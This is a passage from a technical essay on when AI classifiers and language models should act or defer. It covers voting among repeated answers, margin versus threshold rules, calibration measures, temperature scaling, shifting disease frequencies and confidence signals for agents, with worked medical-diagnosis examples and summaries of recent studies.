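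In the first row of the table, the leader is ahead of every rival by 32 to 1 after five readings, but its posterior probability is only 32/81, or 40%. To guarantee a posterior probability of 95%, a designer would have to raise the ratio cut-off from 20 to 931. Patients for whom only one rival is left would then need ten readings under the ratio test, compared with five under the posterior test. This is because the ratio cut-off has to be safe for the worst arrangement of rivals, whereas the posterior test takes account of the actual arrangement in each case.

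According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, finding the test that exactly minimises the average number of observations under every hypothesis is unmanageable with more than two hypotheses, even if the observations are independent. Lorden proved that, with suitably corrected cut-offs, the number of extra observations his pairwise test needs shrinks to zero, which is a stronger result than a ratio approaching 1. But this too is a limit as errors become very rare, so it doesn't determine which test is better at a 5% error rate.

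### Votes among repeated answers

Language models usually give varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A system can therefore check an answer by drawing several and counting each as a vote. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each draw is independent and has probability p of being right. The system stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

If the right answer wins after n votes, it has (n + k)/2 of them and the wrong answer has (n − k)/2. The probability of any particular sequence like this is

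p^((n + k)/2) × (1 − p)^((n − k)/2)

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins after the same number of votes. Its probability is the same expression with p and 1 − p exchanged, so the original sequence is more probable by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The factor doesn't depend on n. Since every winning sequence for the right answer has a counterpart for the wrong one, the total chances of winning differ by that factor too. One side eventually gets k votes ahead with certainty, so the chance that the right answer wins is

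1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p = 0.9 and k = 3, the factor is 9³ = 729. The vote picks the right answer with probability 729/730, or 99.86%, after an average of 3.7 draws, compared with 90% for a single draw.

Voting helps much less when the model is barely better than chance. With p = 0.6, stopping at a lead of three gives the right answer 77% of the time and takes 8.1 draws on average. If p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the answer less accurate. At p = 0.4, a lead of three gives the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten does so less than 2% of the time.

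With more than two possible answers, the distribution of the losing votes also matters. Suppose there are six equally likely answers, and each vote goes to the right one with probability 0.6 and to each of the five wrong ones with probability 0.08. Each vote by which one answer leads another multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.08 = 7.5. If the leader has six votes and a single rival has three, the chance that the leader is wrong is 0.24%. If the leader has four votes and each of the other five answers has one, the chance is 1.2%, because five rivals are three votes behind instead of one.

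### Why 53 to 50 can equal 3 to 0

Return to two answers, which are equally likely to be right before any votes. After a votes for the leader and b for its rival, the odds that the leader is right are

(p^a × (1 − p)^b) / (p^b × (1 − p)^a) = (p/(1 − p))^(a − b)

The odds depend only on the difference between a and b. If p is known to be 0.9, the odds are 729 to 1 after a vote of 3 to 0 and also after 53 to 50, because the rival's 50 votes cancel 50 of the leader's and leave three.

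Few people would trust the two results equally, and with good reason. A model that is right 90% of the time should produce about 93 right answers in 103 draws, not 53 or 50. The close vote is strong evidence that p is not 0.9 for this question, but the formula can't use that evidence because it treats p as fixed.

Suppose instead that half of all questions are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.55. The system doesn't know which kind it has. For a vote of 3 to 0, average the probabilities over the two kinds:

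- If the leader is right, three votes in a row have probability (0.9³ + 0.55³)/2 = 0.448.
- If the leader is wrong, they have probability (0.1³ + 0.45³)/2 = 0.046.

The odds are 9.7 to 1, so the leader has a 91% probability of being right. With a vote of 53 to 50, the question is almost certainly hard, because 50 votes on each side are about 10²² times as probable for a hard question as for an easy one. The odds are therefore (0.55/0.45)³, or 1.8 to 1, and the leader has a 65% probability of being right.

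The result doesn't depend on having only two kinds of question. If every value of p between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are 94% for 3 to 0 and 62% for 53 to 50. In practice p is almost never known for an individual question, so a system that stops on a fixed lead should also record the number of votes, and could defer when that number gets too large. The leader's share of the vote would distinguish the two cases, at 100% and 51%, but it may not be a calibrated confidence.

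### A million steps with a lead of three

The best-known use of the lead rule is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

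A language model that attempts the whole puzzle in one run fails after at most a few hundred moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the new position to the next call. It completed every move without an error.

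If a task has s steps and the votes are independent, the chance that every step is right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer, roughly what the experimenters found for short responses, a system without voting has practically no chance of finishing a million moves correctly. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

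The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.9, each extra vote of lead divides the odds of an error at a step by nine, so it allows about nine times as many steps. To have a 95% chance of finishing without an error, the system needs a lead of five for a thousand steps, eight for a million and eleven for a billion. The number of calls is roughly the number of steps times k/(2p − 1), so it grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

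With a lead of three, MAKER needed at least 3.1 million calls. Most steps finished after three votes, and the extra votes on the others added negligible cost. To choose a model, the experimenters estimated each one's total price from its error rate and its price per answer. Of the commercial models they compared, o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because it was far cheaper for the whole task. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models.

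The experiment shows that voting can make a long task reliable, but it doesn't show that a margin is better than a threshold. Accepting the first answer to receive three votes, instead of requiring a lead of three, also gave a perfect solution. At such low error rates, the two rules rarely produce different answers. Unlike a doctor choosing among diagnoses, the model also had a strategy in advance and only one correct move at each step.

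### Stopping once the winner is settled

Many systems sample a fixed number of answers, such as 16, and take the most common one. They can save calls by stopping as soon as the remaining votes can't change the winner. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, call this decision locking. The decision is locked once the leading answer is ahead of each rival by at least the number of calls left, or by at least one more than that if the rival would win a tie.

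Suppose that after 11 of 16 calls, three answers have seven, two and two votes. Even if all five remaining votes go to the same rival, it can only reach seven, so the leader cannot lose if ties go to it. This stopping rule is a relative margin whose cut-off is the number of calls left, so it falls by one after every call. The rule doesn't require estimating p or assuming that the answers are independent.

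Li and Li applied locking to stored sets of 16 answers. It saved 28% of calls on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and 30% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, without changing any final answers. Rules that estimate whether the winner is likely to change saved more calls but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers.

Locking can never save more than half of the budget, because the leading answer can still be overtaken until about half of the calls have returned it. The saving depends on m, the difference in probability between the model's two most common answers. After N of B calls, the expected lead is mN and B − N calls are left. These are equal when N = B/(1 + m), so for large budgets the fraction of the budget saved approaches m/(1 + m). If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the saving is 44%. With a split of 55% to 45%, it is 9%.

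Locking therefore saves the fewest calls on questions where the model's answers are split. On stored answers from two Llama 3 models to MATH, a set of competition problems, Li and Li found that the saving levelled off at 16% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one. On easier school problems, it reached 40% and 47%. Making fewer calls doesn't always give a faster result, because running all 16 at once takes less time than running them in sequence and stopping early, although it saves no calls.

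### Margins among unfinished answers

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, so it may be worth stopping them before they finish. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with hundreds of parallel attempts. Every 2,048 tokens (fragments of words), the system gets a current answer from each unfinished attempt, without ending the attempt, and counts the votes. It stops all the attempts if the leading answer's margin is large enough to withstand later vote changes.

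When a vote moves from the leader to a rival, the gap narrows by two, because the leader loses one and the rival gains one. Suppose the leader has 300 votes and its closest rival has 150. If 100 of the leader's attempts are unfinished and each has a 20% chance of switching, the expected loss in margin is at most 100 × 0.2 × 2 = 40 votes. The system can stop, as long as attempts that currently favour other answers can't close the remaining gap of 110. If 280 of the leader's attempts are unfinished and each has a 30% chance of switching, the expected loss could be 168 votes, which is more than the margin of 150, so the system should continue.

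MARS makes this comparison for every rival, including an answer that hasn't appeared yet. It runs 16 attempts at the same question to completion and uses them to learn how likely an attempt is to switch answers. The predictors include how often an attempt has already changed its answer and how long it has kept the current one. MARS doesn't predict which answer an attempt will switch to. The strictest version assumes that all the switches favour the same rival, and the practical version relaxes this assumption based on what happened in the 16 completed attempts.

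Chen and colleagues tested the method on three reasoning models and three sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, simulating runs of 512 attempts from a stored pool. MARS used between 25% and 47% fewer tokens than letting every attempt finish and taking the most common answer. Accuracy was unchanged in most of these comparisons, and the largest fall was 0.6 percentage points. These savings are in tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the calls that locking saves.

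The theory behind MARS gives an upper bound on the chance that the final winner will differ from the early one. The bound requires the true switching probabilities, independent switches and an extra allowance for chance. The practical version estimates the probabilities and drops the allowance, so the evidence for its reliability comes from the experiments.

A simpler rule, which stops when the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks, did much worse. On one set of problems, it cut a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 70% to 35%. In one of those problems, 89% of attempts initially gave the same wrong answer, and the right one overtook it only in the second half of the run. With such a lead, any rule based only on the current votes would have stopped early. MARS continued because it predicted that many attempts would change their answers.

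### Agreement is not truth

Locking and MARS are both designed to reproduce the result of the full vote, even when that result is wrong. Whether it is correct depends on how often the samples make the same error, which neither method can measure.

Suppose a model averages 90% accuracy over 1,000 questions. If its chance of being right is 90% on every question, stopping at a lead of three votes should leave between one and two wrong answers. But the same average could come from 900 questions that it always gets right and 100 that it always gets wrong. Every vote would end 3 to 0, and 100 of the winners would be wrong. The votes would look more decisive than in the first case, but the error rate would be about 70 times as high.

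Real models fall between these extremes. Li and Li examined stored answers from the larger Llama 3 model to the MATH problems. As the number of answers per problem rose from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems for which the right answer appeared at least once rose from 80% to 95%, but the accuracy of the most common answer stayed near 60%. Generating more answers made the right one more likely to appear but had little effect on how often it was the most common.

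How the errors are distributed can matter more than how many there are. Li and Li consider 16 calls, each of which gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and no answer with probability 0.1. They calculate that the right answer wins 7% of the time if the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong answer, and 89% of the time if it is spread evenly over 32 wrong answers. The most likely answer can therefore win reliably even when its probability is low, provided that the errors are spread over many different answers.

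Changing the prompt between calls can sometimes keep a model from repeating the same error. When Li and Li asked a small Qwen model to sort 16 words, shuffling the words before each call raised the accuracy of the vote from 57% to 79%, though individual answers were no more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, an initial test showed a gain of 6 percentage points, but the gain on 768 new questions was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

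Even the Hanoi experiment had some shared errors. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two separate runs, which suggested that the errors were independent. Over the full million moves, however, when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

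In a diagnostic system, repeated answers also provide different evidence from repeated tests. If a model reads the same patient's record 100 times, the votes measure how consistently it interprets that record but add no findings about the patient. A 60-vote lead for pneumonia can't reveal a clot that no one has scanned for, and if the record is misleading, more votes will usually make the wrong diagnosis look more secure.

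## What calibration each rule needs

If a system acts only on answers with a probability of at least 0.90, no more than 10% of those answers should be wrong, but only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. A ten-to-one lead over the runner-up can also mislead, even in a system that passes the usual calibration tests.

### Checking the top answer

A system's top answer is calibrated if, among all cases where the system gives it probability t, it is right a fraction t of the time. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this top-label calibration in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. It does not require the probabilities of lower-ranked answers to be calibrated.

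Few cases have exactly the same probability, so testers sort them into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on English medical exam questions with four options each. The table gives the results for 1,408 questions after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

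| Average top probability | Share right | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.287 | 0.368 | 19 |
| 0.358 | 0.322 | 180 |
| 0.452 | 0.361 | 277 |
| 0.549 | 0.471 | 244 |
| 0.652 | 0.621 | 248 |
| 0.752 | 0.749 | 271 |
| 0.828 | 0.923 | 169 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the first two columns, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. It is about 0.055 for this table. Mariya's figure, which uses 15 bins and averages over 20 random splits of the questions, is 0.068. Before the correction it was 0.39, because the model gave its top answers an average probability of 0.95 and got 56% of them right.

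An average can hide calibration errors that matter at a particular threshold. In this table, top answers with stated probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 are right eight or nine percentage points less often than stated. Those above 0.8 are right more often than stated, so a threshold of 0.80 would give an error rate of 8%, rather than the 17% implied by the stated probabilities.

The choice of bins also affects the result. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) points out that several language models often give probabilities that fall exactly between two bins, so the ECE depends on which bin those cases go into. Zollo and colleagues cite evidence that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

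A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a threshold will be useful. A system that is right 56% of the time could give every top answer a probability of 0.56. Its ECE would be zero, but no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Jais-adapted-7B-chat, the other model Mariya tested, came close to this on Arabic questions. After temperature scaling, its ECE was only 0.042, but 98% of its top probabilities fell in two bins that averaged 0.27 and 0.33.

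### Checking every answer

A stricter test checks each answer separately. Of the patients to whom a system gives a 15% probability of pulmonary embolism, 15% should have one, whether embolism ranks first or fifth among their possible diagnoses. Testers measure this by repeating the binning for each disease, using every patient each time, and averaging the errors over the diseases.

Doctors need this kind of calibration when they treat a disease that isn't the most likely one, such as the embolism that had a probability of 0.15 and ranked behind pneumonia. Testing calibration only on the top answer provides no evidence about whether that 0.15 is accurate.

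The test requires far more data. With 50 diseases and ten bins, there are 500 comparisons, and a rare disease may have no patients in the upper bins. The average error can also make calibration look better than it is, because most diseases have a probability near zero for most patients, and these easy cases lower the average.

### What a margin needs

Among patients for whom the top answer leads the runner-up by three to one, the top answer should be right three times as often. Neither of the two tests guarantees this. Suppose a system sees four equal-sized groups of patients. It always ranks disease A first and disease B second, and it splits the remaining probability equally between two other diseases, whose probabilities are accurate.

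| Group | Stated A and B | True A and B | Stated odds, A to B | True odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.20 | 2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30 | 3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.10 | 2.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

When the system gives A a probability of 0.60, A is the true disease for 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, which averages 60%. The averages also match at every other stated probability, for both A and B. The system therefore passes the calibration tests for its top answer and for each answer separately, but its stated odds are wrong in all four groups. Under a margin rule with a cut-off of three to one, the system acts only on group 2, where A is really 1.7 times as common as B, and defers on group 4, where A is six times as common.

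A designer can read a margin as odds only if the top two answers are calibrated together. The designer can check this by keeping only the cases in which one of the two is true and sorting them by their stated odds. At odds of R to 1, the top answer should be true in R/(R + 1) of these cases, or 75% at three to one. In group 2, it would be true in only 0.50/0.80 of them, or 63%. This check tests only the ratio, so it doesn't show how often both answers are wrong.

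### Calibration among the accepted cases

Group 2 also shows how selecting cases can spoil calibration. Among all patients whose top answer has a stated probability of 0.60, that answer is right 60% of the time. Among those the margin rule accepts, that answer is right 50% of the time. A threshold on the top probability can't cause this problem, because it accepts or refuses all cases with the same top probability together.

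Zollo and colleagues study how to make probabilities accurate among the accepted cases. Common recalibration methods have only one or two adjustable numbers, so they can't correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of patients and underconfident about others. A separate function, the selector, can reject the patients whom the recalibration fits badly. Zollo and colleagues train the selector and the recalibration together, so that the recalibration adapts to the cases that remain. On medical imaging and other image classification tasks, their method consistently had a lower calibration error than a wide range of other selection and recalibration methods.

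Better calibration may reduce accuracy. Zollo and colleagues describe a system that assigns a probability of 0.70 to two groups of predictions, one right 99% of the time and the other right 70% of the time. The system could reject the first group and keep the second. That makes sense if a clinician will weigh the probability, but not if the system will act on its own and the aim is to avoid errors. The training also targets a fixed coverage, so results may be worse if a hospital later uses a different one.

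### When a good ranking is enough

A hospital can choose a cut-off by running the system on past patients whose diagnoses are known, counting the errors each cut-off would have allowed, and picking one that keeps them low enough. The system's scores then only need to rank right answers above wrong ones, and don't have to be accurate as probabilities.

The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

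Recalibration often doesn't change how a system ranks cases. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces scores with new values that never fall as the original score rises. It can create ties but can't reverse the order of two cases, so apart from ties the system acts on the same cases at any given coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three kinds of neural network but barely reduced their shortfall from a perfect ranking. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because averaging can change the order of the cases.

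A cut-off chosen this way is reliable only while new patients resemble the past ones. Some statistical guarantees on a system's errors also hold without calibration, but only under the same condition.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax function. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Designers usually choose the T that maximizes the overall likelihood of the true answers in a labelled set.

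The log-odds margin at temperature T is

log(p₁/p₂) = (z₁ − z₂)/T

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds margin by the same positive number, T, so it doesn't change how cases rank by margin. If the designer also divides the cut-off by T, the system acts on the same cases as before.

The top probability has no such protection. Write gⱼ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of answer j. Then

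p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g₂/T) + exp(−g₃/T) + … )

The sum has a term for every rival, and changing T doesn't scale them all by the same factor. Dividing the logits by three reversed the order of two cases in an earlier example, and a temperature below 1 can do the same.

| | Logits (0, −1, −20) | Logits (0, −1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds margin, T = 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Top probability, T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
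| Log-odds margin, T = 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Top probability, T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The first case has one close rival, and the second has two that are further away. At T = 1, the close rival contributes exp(−1) = 0.37 to the sum, while the other two together contribute 2 × exp(−1.5) = 0.45, so the second case has the lower top probability. At T = 0.5, the contributions are exp(−2) = 0.14 and 2 × exp(−3) = 0.10, so the second case has the higher top probability. The two top probabilities are equal when T is about 0.72. The second case has the larger margin at every temperature.

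At very low temperatures, the closest rival contributes almost the whole sum, so the top probability ranks cases in the same order as the log-odds margin. At very high temperatures, all the rivals contribute almost equally, so the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit.

Changing the temperature T can also change which of two inputs has the larger probability margin, because that margin depends on the top probability as well as the gap between the top two logits. For logits of (0, −1, −20) and (0, −1.1, −1.1), the probability margins are 0.46 and 0.40 at T = 1, but 0.987 and 0.988 at T = 0.2.

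Reordering by top probability has little effect in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites experiments in which the reordering slightly improved the ranking, and argues that the possible gain is limited. But the numbers themselves can change enormously. For Qwen on the English questions, Mariya found an average best T of 8.7. At that temperature, a ten-to-one lead computed from the raw logits becomes 1.3 to one, and a corrected lead of ten to one requires a raw lead of about 500 million to one.

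### When disease frequencies change

A calibrated system can become miscalibrated without any change to its software. Suppose it gives a patient with chest pain a probability of 0.60 for pulmonary embolism, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.20 for everything else. The odds of embolism against pneumonia are then three to one, which is the odds before any findings multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the findings.

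Now an outbreak makes pneumonia four times as common relative to every other disease. If each disease still produces the same findings, the likelihood ratio doesn't change. The prior odds of embolism against pneumonia fall fourfold, so the posterior odds do too, from 3:1 to 3:4. Multiplying pneumonia's 0.20 by four and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gives 0.375 for embolism, 0.50 for pneumonia and 0.125 for the rest.

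Unless someone corrects it, the system still returns a probability of 0.60 for embolism and a lead of three to one. It will act on embolism whether the rule is a threshold of 0.50 or a ratio cut-off of three to one, and it will be wrong in 62.5% of such cases.

Moving the cut-off is a poor remedy. Suppose the system also favors pneumonia over embolism by 3 to 1 for a second patient, whose true odds have risen to 12 to 1. The system reports the same lead for both patients, although its top answer is now much safer than before for the second and probably wrong for the first. Temperature scaling can't separate the two cases either, because it divides both margins by the same number.

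The hospital can correct the probabilities by multiplying each disease's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling them so they sum to 1. In a softmax classifier, this means adding log(new frequency / old frequency) to each logit. The correction works only if the hospital knows how common each disease was in the training data and how common it is now, and if the patients with each disease resemble those in the training data.

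That last condition often fails when a system moves to another hospital. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* includes a test of a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system than the hospitals that supplied its training images. Its accuracy at each coverage fell further below the ideal, and reweighting the disease frequencies doesn't repair a ranking that has worsened.

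Language models add a difficulty because they learn how common diseases are from text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) notes that training data covers common and rare diseases unevenly, which widens the gap between how readily a model generates a disease's name and how likely the disease is. To correct this, a hospital would have to estimate the frequencies the model learned, because it would have no list of them.

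Multiple-choice tests show a similar bias. When Mariya counted both Arabic and Latin option letters, Jais chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was right for only 24%. Adding a separate correction to each option's logit might help, but Mariya didn't test this.

### Confidence that a model states

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The score is generated text, and it can be high for almost every answer. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, Sider Fusion, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 answered 237 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Each model gave a score of 8 or more to between 94% and 99% of all its answers, and to between 88% and 94% of its wrong ones.

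Acting only on answers with a score of at least 8 would therefore have cut the error rate slightly, from 30.0% to 28.9% for GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 12.8% for Gemini.

Stated confidence can also be no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares several ways of obtaining it for questions about medical images. On one set of questions, which the models got right about 20% of the time, every method had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, so no cut-off could have made either rule work there.

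An agent's stated confidence is less informative partway through a multi-step task, when a system might use it to decide whether to continue, than at the end. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded, and the ECE was 0.46. By the end, the average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34. Confidence also separated successes from failures much better at the end. Three different ways of asking for confidence gave the same pattern.

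*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that return noisy results, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. This makes it hard to decide between acting and seeking more evidence, because a search that adds little information may still push an agent's stated confidence past the threshold for acting.

### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one. Each question then has a top probability and a margin, as with the classifiers in the earlier sections.

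Mariya measured these for Qwen and Jais on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions. The AUROC in the table is for the log-odds margin, and the last column is the error rate if the model answers only the 20% of questions with the largest margins.

| Model and questions | Error rate, all questions | ECE before and after temperature scaling | AUROC | Error rate, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 44% | 0.39, 0.07 | 0.73 | 10% |
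| Qwen, Arabic | 57% | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Jais, English | 63% | 0.24, 0.04 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69% | 0.31, 0.04 | 0.58 | 54% |

Qwen on English had the highest ECE after temperature scaling but by far the most useful ranking, so a hospital that compared these systems on ECE alone would choose badly. The top probability ranked the answers about as well as the margin did, with an AUROC 0.002 higher for Qwen and about 0.015 higher for Jais. Qwen and Jais are both small models, and Mariya ran them at reduced numerical precision. The English and Arabic questions also come from different exams, so the results don't isolate the effect of language.

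A more accurate model can leave fewer errors above a high threshold. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* tested the model Jev on specialty-training exam questions in Spanish and English. A threshold of 0.90 would have caught 22 of Jev's 26 errors across the two languages, and the other four had probabilities between 0.90 and 0.96. Stronger models are also harder to evaluate because they make fewer errors. The paper found four errors per language too few to measure how well a model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

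Long lists of options also cause problems. A second set of questions in the same paper had 52 diagnostic cases, 29 of which had 11 or more options. The software for one model, Laya, warned that its probabilities for those 29 cases were uncalibrated.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes a diagnosis in its own words. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a five-token name. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant". Once it had generated that token, the rest of the name was almost inevitable, so the later tokens had high probabilities and the average over all five was 0.754. Averaging can therefore hide the model's uncertainty about a long name. If the first token has a probability of 0.10 and each of the other four has 0.99, the average is 0.81, but the probability of the whole name is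 about 0.10.

A model's probabilities may also respond weakly to missing evidence. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), removing essential details from medical exam questions generally raised models' uncertainty much less than adding an explicit option to abstain did. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. Part of the study excludes OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't release their token probabilities.

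Research hasn't settled whether stated confidence or token probability is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three earlier studies. One found stated confidence better calibrated, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence. The paper's own experiments offer a partial explanation for these differences, since the signal that looks better can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

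### Predictors trained on past errors

The other approach is to train a model on an agent's past successes and failures to predict whether it will succeed next time. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions about hospital records. The agent translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, runs the query and often revises it. A small text classifier reads the agent's reasoning, queries, error messages and results, and predicts whether the answer is correct.

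The classifier's raw scores were overconfident. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, 44% of its answers scored above 0.90, but only 71% of those were correct. A cut-off of 0.90 corresponds to gaining one point for a right answer and losing nine for a wrong one. Under that scoring, acting on those answers would lose an average of 1.9 points per answer.

Song and colleagues therefore applied isotonic regression before setting any threshold. They fitted it to 2,160 questions held out of the classifier's training and tested it on another 2,101. The ECE fell from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07. They then tried penalties of one, four and nine points for a wrong answer, with the following results for GPT-4o-mini:

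| Cut-off | Coverage | Share of delivered answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 95% |

The share of right answers was above the cut-off in every row, as it should be when the probabilities are calibrated. With the larger GPT-4o, a cut-off of 0.50 raised accuracy from 54% to 69% and lowered coverage from 84% to 55%. At a cut-off of 0.90, the system withheld almost every answer because only three test questions had a calibrated probability that high. Calibration showed that the agent wasn't reliable enough for those stakes, but it couldn't improve the agent's answers.

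The trained classifier ranked answers much better than token probabilities did. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC on the test questions was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for an uncertainty measure based on token probabilities. The query results were useful evidence. With an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the classifier's input included one step of the agent's work as well as the question.

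These results depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether answers were correct. When two of the researchers checked a sample of its hardest decisions, they disagreed with 26% of them. Each agent also needs a classifier trained on its own past work. The AUROC was 0.92 for the two least accurate agents, whose failures produced obvious signs such as database errors, but 0.76 for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues suggest that this signal may fade as agents improve and their failures become less obvious.

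Training can also improve an agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents during training for stating confidence that matched the outcome of the task. The agents learned to identify earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. Such a score could help a system decide which tasks to hand over, but would help less in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

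In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared all these kinds of signal on the same 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for assistants that use software tools. At each point, an agent could choose among up to four actions: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. Liu and colleagues copied the environment, tried every available action, and scored each on task success, cost and whether it caused a serious error. None of the four actions hands the task to someone else, so the comparison covers when to act and when to ask or search, but not when to defer.

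They tested 18 ways of choosing and compared each with the best policy of always taking the same kind of action. Only three did better. The table shows the best one and some of the others.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Trained predictor of each action's outcome | +0.0092 |
| Stated confidence, cut-off adjusted for costs | +0.0024 |
| Stated confidence | −0.0111 |
| Token uncertainty, cut-off adjusted for costs | −0.0057 |
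| Token uncertainty | −0.0094 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | −0.0073 |

Taking costs into account helped both stated confidence and token uncertainty, and it moved stated confidence from below the fixed policy to above it. The trained predictor did best on familiar kinds of task, but it gained nothing over the fixed policy on 89 kinds it hadn't seen. Even on the familiar kinds, its gain was uncertain, because the range of plausible gains included zero when Liu and colleagues allowed for the limited number of task types.

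A predictor that chooses well at single decisions can still do harm over a whole task. When Liu and colleagues let one such predictor control a Qwen3-8B agent throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered the overall score by 0.071. They then made it hand control back to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. This version overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.034 compared with the unaided agent. But it also behaved less safely, with more frequent serious errors in every test where the team reported such errors separately.

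## Missing, duplicate and coexisting answers

Both rules and the usual calibration tests take the list of possible answers as given. But a list can leave out the patient's disease or include it under two names, and a patient can have two of the listed diseases at once. Each of these problems affects the two rules differently.

### When the true answer isn't on the list

Suppose a system can choose only among pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and a strained muscle, and the patient has an aortic dissection. Softmax still makes the three probabilities sum to one. If the logits are −2, −5 and −6, embolism gets 0.94 and pneumonia 0.05, so embolism passes both a threshold of 0.90 and a margin of 0.80.

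Logits of 8, 5 and 4 give the same probabilities, because softmax uses only the gaps between logits. The low scores for all three diseases may have been a sign that none of them fitted the patient, but softmax discards that information before either rule applies.

The probabilities are conditional on the patient having one of the listed diseases. If there is a chance u that the patient has none of them, the top answer's probability is (1 − u)p₁. With u at 0.30, the probability of embolism falls from 0.94 to 0.66. The ratio of embolism to pneumonia stays at 20 to 1 because both probabilities shrink by the same factor. A log-odds margin can therefore be accurate even when neither disease is likely.

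Adding "none of these" to the list doesn't fully solve the problem. Dalitz (2009) points out in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that a classifier learns an answer from examples, and that no training set can represent every unknown condition.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

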